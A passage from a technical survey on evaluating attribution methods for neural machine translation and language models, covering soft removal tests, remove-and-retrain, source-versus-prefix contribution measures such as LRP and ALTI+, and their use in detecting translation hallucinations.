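Greedy search needs the fewest words partly because it is designed to, just as prediction difference is bound to win the one-word removal test. The joined sentences allow a fairer comparison because no method optimises for them directly. Greedy search, gradient norm and attention produce similar shares of explanations that include any word from the wrong sentence. Gradient times input does much worse, as it did in the proxy-model test.

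Integrated gradients did worse than attention here, although it performed best in He and colleagues' tests. The results may differ because He and colleagues added up its scores over a whole translation, which lets errors in individual scores cancel. Vafa and colleagues needed a separate ranking for every output word, so errors could not cancel this way.

Like the search of Hase and colleagues, greedy search may return only one of two redundant words. It can also make a poor first choice when a prediction depends on two words together. If "She" depends on both *Sie* and *hat*, neither word alone may raise the probability of "She" much, so the search may first add an irrelevant word and never remove it.

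### Using the scores themselves

Ordinary removal tests use only the ranking, so they treat scores of 0.51 and 0.49 like scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft versions that damage each word by an amount that depends on its score. If word $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each entry of its embedding with probability $s_i$ and sets the others to zero, and soft comprehensiveness does the same with probability $1 - s_i$.

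A comparison of the ordinary and soft tests measured how often each scored a real explanation above a random one, using text classifiers and five explanation methods, including attention and integrated gradients. The share was 39% for ordinary comprehensiveness and 53% for soft comprehensiveness, and 35% and 46% for the two versions of sufficiency. The soft tests did better, but only soft comprehensiveness exceeded the 50% expected by chance, and only slightly. Either the tests are poor or many of the explanations were no better than random, and we cannot tell which from these percentages. The tests also ranked the methods differently. DeepLIFT beat random explanations most often under soft comprehensiveness but was second from last under the ordinary version.

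Zhao and Shan adapted the soft tests to text generation when they introduced ReAGent. They found that the probability of a single token was too sensitive with such a large vocabulary, so they measured the change in the whole distribution with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. The comparison covered ReAGent and seven other methods, on six language models and three tasks: completing a related pair such as Japan and Tokyo, answering questions about short stories, and continuing biographies. For the longer outputs, it used the average result over every fifth token. The table gives soft comprehensiveness for five methods, as the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and that of random explanations, so zero means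 no better than random.

| Method | OPT 350M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 6.7B | GPT-2 354M | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 0.01 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.19 | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3.44 | 2.94 |
| LIME | 0.22 | −1.43 | −1.48 | 2.27 | 3.47 | 2.09 |
| ReAGent | 2.19 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 3.20 | 5.47 | 3.92 |

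ReAGent ranks first on every model. Integrated gradients ranks above attention on all three GPT models but below it on the two larger OPT models, so their order changes with the model even when the test and tasks stay the same. ReAGent also ranks first in soft sufficiency on every model except GPT-J.

ReAGent's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. It rates words by replacing many of them at once, which resembles the way the test damages the input. Its results also vary with its settings. On the word-pair task with the smaller GPT-2, it scored 4.0 when Zhao and Shan averaged five random runs but 1.5 when they averaged three, below the 1.8 for integrated gradients.

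Huang and Chan identified a more basic flaw in the soft tests, which reward methods whose scores are large on average. A map that gives every word a score of 1 gets a full score of 1 on both tests, although it doesn't show which words matter. Soft sufficiency keeps the entire input, so nothing changes, and soft comprehensiveness removes the entire input. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two results to get a single measure of faithfulness, on which this map would score 2 unless the scores were rescaled first.

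Huang and Chan correct for this by replacing each score $s_i$ with $s_i^{\alpha}$, choosing $\alpha$ separately for each map so that its average score equals a fixed target. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the input, and the test can be repeated with different targets. They also run the test both with the attention weights recomputed and with the original weights held fixed. Recomputing the weights allows attention to shift to other words after the removal, while holding them fixed mostly measures the loss of the removed content.

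### Random baselines and the choice of replacement

Removing words nearly always does some damage, so a large drop supports an explanation only if removing random words causes a smaller one. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made this comparison for attention and gradients on seven language models, using four English classification tasks. They kept the 20% of words that each method ranked highest and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping the same number of random words. They tested both deleting the other words and replacing them with words from other examples.

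With deletion, the explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, most of them for gradients. On short film reviews, attention generally did better than gradients. But replacing words instead of deleting them could change which method did better. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random words 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement, while gradients stayed at about 84% and 83%.

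Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions and trusting a result more when the two agree. They also found almost no correlation between how well an explanation does in this test and how much it overlaps with the words people marked as important. But their tests involved a single label, and Zhao and Shan left translation to future work, so neither study settles the ranking for translation models.

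### Retraining after the removal

A more thorough way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the top-ranked part of every training and test image, train a classifier from scratch, and rate the explanation higher the more accuracy drops.

An experiment on artificial data showed the benefit of retraining. Only four of the 16 inputs contained information about the answer, and the ranking deliberately put the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as these inputs were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until only the four useful inputs were left to remove. When the same test with retraining was run on photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings.

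ROAR can miss a faithful explanation if the data contain redundant clues. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier might use only "great". An explanation that highlights "great" is right, but after its removal a new classifier can learn from "liked" and do just as well. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores with each new model. They mask the top 10% of the words, retrain, score the remaining words, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left. If $b(r)$ is the performance after masking a share $r$ of the words at random and $p(r)$ is the performance after masking those an explanation chose, their summary score is

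$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\, dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\, dr}$$

A score of zero is no better than random. The table gives the results, in percent, for recurrent classifiers with attention on four of the eight datasets.

| Task | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
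| Sentences from film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Questions that need three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention scored higher on average than gradient norm on all eight datasets, though the difference was often smaller than the margin of error. Integrated gradients was the best method on film reviews but worse than random on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With RoBERTa, a Transformer, integrated gradients scored 56.7 on that task and was the best of the three gradient methods. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general and that users should test the methods on their own model and task.

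Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained about 1,350 networks. The result also depends on a model other than the one that produced the explanations, as it does with a proxy. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a type of model and not any particular trained one.

The pattern of removals can also leak information. If an explanation masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any remaining "bad" signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look worse than it is. Retraining tests can also make a method look too good, as an experiment by Song and colleagues on bird photographs shows. After they removed 90% of the pixels at random and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was 62%. When they instead removed a single random rectangle of the same size, accuracy was 5%. Neither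 choice used any information about the classifier, but ROAR would give the rectangle a far better score as an explanation.

A compromise is to train the model once on incomplete inputs before explaining it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a model on masked text, then masks the top-ranked words step by step and recomputes the scores each time, without further training. The same model is therefore both explained and tested. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model on incomplete inputs, which needed only one graphics processor. The results still apply only to the fine-tuned model.

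## Separating the source sentence from the words already written

Most of the tests above concern which individual words mattered. Explanations can also address how much an output word depended on the source sentence as a whole and how much on the prefix. Suppose a model has produced "She has written the". If it continues with "letter", much of that prediction should be attributed to the German word *Brief*. If it continues with "report" because that word often followed those four in training, almost none of the prediction should be attributed to the German sentence. Researchers call fluent output that is not based on the source a hallucination. A method that correctly measured the source's contribution could warn users about such translations.

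### Why the totals are hard to compare

Cross-attention weights cannot give the split, because they add up to one over the source words at every step. The prefix takes a different route. Each decoder layer adds the output of cross-attention to a vector $r_t$ that it has already computed from the prefix, through a shortcut called a residual connection:

$$r_t + \sum_j \alpha_j f(h_j)$$

If $r_t$ has a length of 10 and the sum has a length of 0.5, the source hardly changes the result. If the sum also has a length of 10, the source has a large effect on it. The weights $\alpha_j$ can be identical in both cases.

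Gradient norms and prediction difference give scores to both the source and the prefix, but the totals for the two sides are hard to compare. Gradient norms are never negative, so 25 source words with small, noisy gradients can have a larger total than three prefix words that determined the prediction. Prediction difference can be measured by removing a whole side at once, but each side's share then depends on which is removed first. Suppose "letter" has a probability of 0.90 with the full context, 0.20 without the source, 0.30 without the prefix and 0.01 without either. Removing the source first accounts for 0.70 of the total fall of 0.89, or 79%. If the prefix is removed first, removing the source accounts for only 0.29, or 33%. Neither order is more correct, and running a decoder without a source puts it far from the conditions it was trained in.

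Integrated gradients can divide the whole fall in the model's output between the source and the prefix if both start from a baseline. But the scores can be negative, so the source might get 130% and the prefix −30%.

### Attention to tokens that contain almost nothing

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, argue that attention weights indirectly show how much a model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words already written. They trained a six-layer German-English Transformer on 1.9 million sentence pairs and compared its attention with human alignments for 508 pairs. In the best layer, 60.6% of the alignment errors fell into three kinds, all of which put the most weight on the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark.

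The end-of-sentence token added almost nothing, as in the model of Kobayashi and colleagues, because its value vectors had a length of nearly zero. Attention weight on this token therefore lets the prefix dominate. In all five training runs, one of the two final tokens added almost nothing: the end-of-sentence token in four runs and the punctuation mark in the other.

To check that the prefix really was dominant at those steps, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added random noise to all the source embeddings, left the prefix alone, and measured the variance of the output word's probability over $N$ noisy copies $\hat{x}^n$:

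$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^n) - \bar{P}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average probability over the copies. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives $C_T$, the prefix's contribution. The standard deviation of the noise was 1% of each embedding's length. For noise this small, the first-order approximation gives

$$C_S(y_t) \approx 0.01^2 \sum_j \lVert e_j \rVert^2\, \lVert g_j \rVert^2$$

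so the measure is close to a sum of squared gradient norms. It can miss a decisive word whose effect has levelled off, and it tends to grow with the number of words.

In the main example, the prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen", and smoothed gradients attributed this to "ladies". The model split the name *Burtone* into three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also depended on the pieces before them. Words with a large prefix contribution tended to have attention on the final tokens.

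Over the whole test set, 49.1% of adpositions (words like "of" and "by") had more than half of their attention on the final tokens, as did 33.9% of particles, 24% of nouns and 6.8% of numerals. This roughly fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that function words depend less on particular source positions. But the figures for determiners and auxiliary verbs, which are also function words, were only 9.4% and 4.5%.

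Ignoring the final tokens lowered the alignment error rate (AER) from 47.7 to 39.3, so the smaller weights still contained useful links. Also weighting each head by its gradient lowered the AER to 38.5.

The paper's full title adds that attention weights "largely explain model predictions", which is more than these results establish. They show that weight on an empty token is a sign of a small contribution from the source, but not that the remaining weights rank the other source words correctly. Most of the evidence is also correlational, since nobody moved the weight off the final tokens to see whether the predictions changed.

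### Dividing a fixed total

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to get shares that always add up to one. The total is the raw score of the model's top-ranked word, and each layer passes on all the relevance it receives. If input $i$ adds $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the input receives

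$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \cdot \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})}$$

The full rule also includes the unit's constant offset. If a unit has a relevance of 0.4 and its three inputs add 3, 1 and −2, the inputs receive relevances of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Softmax and some other operations don't have this form, so Voita and colleagues replaced them with linear approximations.

Some of the relevance crosses into the encoder at each decoder layer, and the rest ends up on the prefix. With the total scaled to one,

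$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The rule counts only positive contributions. Voita and colleagues also tried a version that counts negative ones equally, but rejected it because its heat maps looked unreasonable to them. A different rule would give different percentages.

They applied the method to English-French Transformers, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share of the influence on each prediction fell as the translation grew and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token, which the model apparently predicts mostly from the words it has already written. Models relied more on the source as their training data increased from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. During training, the source's share first fell, then rose, and then slowly fell again.

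The most informative experiments fed the model the beginning of an unrelated sentence as its prefix. Even one unrelated word made the source's share drop sharply. The drop was smallest after minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own translations as well as human ones and so avoids the mismatch created by teacher forcing. Replacing 10% of the prefix words with random ones during training also raised the source's share, while doing the same to source words lowered it. These results support the method because each change in training moved the shares in the expected direction.

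Voita and colleagues found that the source's end-of-sentence token contributed more to the translation than any other source token. This is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that the token's value vectors were close to zero in most of the German-English models. The studies used different language pairs, but the difference in methods may also contribute to the conflict. Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation, which assigns relevance through the softmax as well as the values, so a token might receive relevance for drawing attention away from the others.

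### Measuring what each vector adds

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced another way to divide the total, called ALTI+. They rewrite the output $\tilde{y}$ of each attention block as a sum of vectors $T_j$, one for each input position and one for the residual connection, plus a constant. Input $j$ gets a high score if its vector is close to the output:

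$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y} - T_j \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y} - T_k \rVert_1)}$$

Suppose the output is (3, 1), the sum of (2, 1), (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The output's L1 norm is 4, and the three vectors are at distances of 1, 2.5 and 4.5 from it. Subtracting each distance from the norm and setting negative results to zero gives numerators of 3, 1.5 and 0, so the shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. A long vector that points away from the output gets a share of zero, whereas it would score highly under the method of Kobayashi and colleagues, which uses vector lengths.

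ALTI+ then combines the shares across layers by multiplying them along each path and adding up the paths. If a decoder layer takes 40% from cross-attention and 60% from the layer below, and the vectors below were already 30% source, the source's total is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%. ALTI+ accounts for mixing between positions in the encoder the same way. In the German-English model, only 41% of an average final encoder vector came from the word at its own position.

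The cross-attention scores had an AER of 38.8 in the fifth of six decoder layers, compared with 41.4 for vector lengths and 47.7 for attention weights. In almost every layer, the residual connection's share tended to be larger when the end-of-sentence token received more weight, which supports the earlier account of that token.

Ferrando and colleagues also provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. They kept the cases where BLEU fell from at least 20 to at most 3, and in these the source's share was much lower. In a multilingual model, the share was also low when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which had little training data.

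ALTI+ stops at the decoder's last vector, before the final softmax, so it gives the same explanation for every candidate word. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks between attention blocks. These omissions matter less for a question about the source as a whole than for explaining why the model chose "written" over "wrote".

### Can the source's share detect hallucinations?

Provoked hallucinations may differ from those a model produces by itself. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore released 3,415 translations from a German-English Transformer, each labelled by professional annotators. About 300 were hallucinations. In one, a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening windows with a view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

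The labels distinguish fully detached translations, which are unrelated to the source, from strongly detached ones, which keep some of its content, and oscillatory ones, which repeat words or phrases. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more likely to be a hallucination than a random non-hallucinated translation. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

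The baseline to beat is the average log-probability of the translation's words, which needs no explanation method. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, compared it with the source's average share under ALTI+. For detecting fully detached translations, ALTI+ had an AUROC of 98.7, against 93.5 for log-probability. When each detector's threshold was set to catch 90% of these translations, 67.4% of those flagged by ALTI+ were fully detached, against 31.0% for log-probability.

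Across all hallucinations, ALTI+ had almost no advantage. Its AUROC was 84.9 against 83.0, and at the same 90% level only 12.5% of its flags were correct, against 13.9%. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole translation hides cases where only part of it is detached. Precision would also be lower in everyday use, because the data set contains translations picked from 1.8 million because they were likely to be bad.

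Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for unusual attention instead. They averaged the last layer's weights over heads and output words to get one distribution $\pi$ over the $n$ source tokens. Their first score is its distance from equal weights:

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| \pi_j - \frac{1}{n} \right|$$

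If one of five tokens has a weight of 0.80 and the others have 0.05 each, the first score is 0.60. The second score compares $\pi$ with the attention from good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances. The combined detector uses the first score when that score is extreme and the second score otherwise. The table gives AUROC for these detectors and several others on the same translations.

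| Detector | All | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 71.1 | 80.2 |
| Share of source words with little attention | 79.4 | 95.8 | 59.5 | 77.4 |
| Attention, distance from equal weights | 80.4 | 96.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Attention, distance from good translations | 84.2 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 77.6 |
| Attention, combined | 87.2 | 96.6 | 85.7 | 78.9 |
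| ALTI+ | 84.3 | 98.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| CometKiwi | 87.0 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 81.8 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.9 | 84.6 | 89.7 |

CometKiwi is a separate model trained to predict human quality ratings. LaBSE, another separate model, measures whether two sentences in different languages have similar meanings, and it was the best detector overall. An explanation method is therefore not the most accurate tool for this job, although the internal detectors need no second model. Log-probability beats all the internal methods on strongly detached translations.

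The results for ALTI+ are good evidence that it measures something real about the source's total influence. The attention results need more caution, because a detector can work by picking up a symptom of a bad translation without measuring the source's influence. For instance, much of the improvement on oscillatory translations came from comparing translations of similar length. The combined detector also missed translations that merely copied the German sentence, which do depend on the source and whose attention looked normal.

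Xu, Agrawal and colleagues built a hallucination detector from the relative contributions of individual tokens (*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, 2023). On English-Chinese and German-English translation, it outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation and large pretrained models.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) tested attention in each layer of the same German-English model by averaging how concentrated it was at each step. For fully detached translations, the AUROC was 94.6 in the third layer but 75.0 in the last. The last layer's AUROC was 46.1 for strongly detached translations and 37.4 for repetitive ones, both worse than guessing.

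The order of averaging probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the 96.4 that Guerreiro and colleagues got from the last layer. In a normal translation, the last layer concentrates on one source word after another, so each step looks concentrated while the average over steps is fairly even. A hallucinating decoder tends to keep its attention in one place, so its average is concentrated too. Onyshchuk and colleagues' best detector, with an AUROC of 95.7, measured how consistently the top position stayed the same.

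The method transferred poorly to summarisation. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% to 74% for a trained classifier. A summary can draw on the right sentence and still misstate it, and attention patterns don't reveal that kind of error.

### When the translator is a large language model

A decoder-only language model processes the prompt and the prefix as one sequence, so each attention head's weights sum to one across the instruction, any example translations, the source sentence and the prefix. The total weight on the source can therefore fall when the prefix matters more. This can't happen in cross-attention, where the weights on the source alone always sum to one.

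These weights still don't measure how much a prediction depends on the source rather than the prefix. Context mixing can carry source information into the prefix positions, so weight on the prefix may be indirect weight on the source. Language models also put large weights on a few tokens called attention sinks. Some of these sinks carry information, unlike the end-of-sentence token in the German-English models. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sinks were most useful for detecting hallucinations when their value vectors were long.

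In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied ALTI, the method behind ALTI+, to Llama-2 and Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further on translation. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and the prompts contained five example translations. For Tower, the source sentence contributed more than any other part of the context throughout the translation. The words already written contributed more as their number grew, and the source contributed less near the end, as Voita and colleagues had found in older models. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar shift in contribution from the prompt to the generated text in language models that continue a passage.

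The examples in the prompt had a surprisingly large effect. In Llama-2, the first of the five contributed more than any of the others in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The order was random, so relevance doesn't explain this. The method may partly explain it, because every later position can draw on an early token, giving that token more paths to the output. But an instruction placed before the examples contributed very little, so position isn't the whole explanation. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Zaranis and colleagues add up the scores in each part of the prompt, and the instruction is short.

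Example translations in the prompt are a third part of the context, and they also change what a low source contribution means. For Tower, low source contribution detected fully detached translations with an AUROC of 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. For Llama-2 from English to Russian, the AUROC was 52.3, barely better than guessing. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example translation, so contribution shifted from the source to that example, whereas Llama-2's were usually not copies. Another language model labelled the translations for this test, so some labels may be wrong.

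*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) used relevance propagation on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to see which parts of a long prompt affected gender-neutral translation. The source tokens always contributed most, so the study excluded them to compare the other parts. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* examined five models. The earlier words that a pronoun refers to contributed a smaller share in the two models that translated best than in the other three. The study found no clear pattern like the one seen in encoder-decoder models.

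All these methods need access to the model. A company that uses a closed commercial translation system may get only the translated text, without weights, gradients or even probabilities. It can still remove a source word and request a new translation, but the new wording may differ for many reasons.

Vasileva and Sim (2026, *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*) faced this problem at a translation company, where attention weights were not available when they checked the output. They instead used a separate word aligner and flagged any run of two or three output words with no link to the source. They wanted to catch small, fluent additions, such as a Dutch translation that named North Korea where the English said only "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". LaBSE, the best detector in the older tests, was inadequate for these because one extra phrase hardly changes the meaning of a sentence.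 An average source share might miss them for the same reason. Even when the aligner finds no source word for "North Korea", it cannot show whether the model took the name from its prefix, its training data or the source's mention of missiles.
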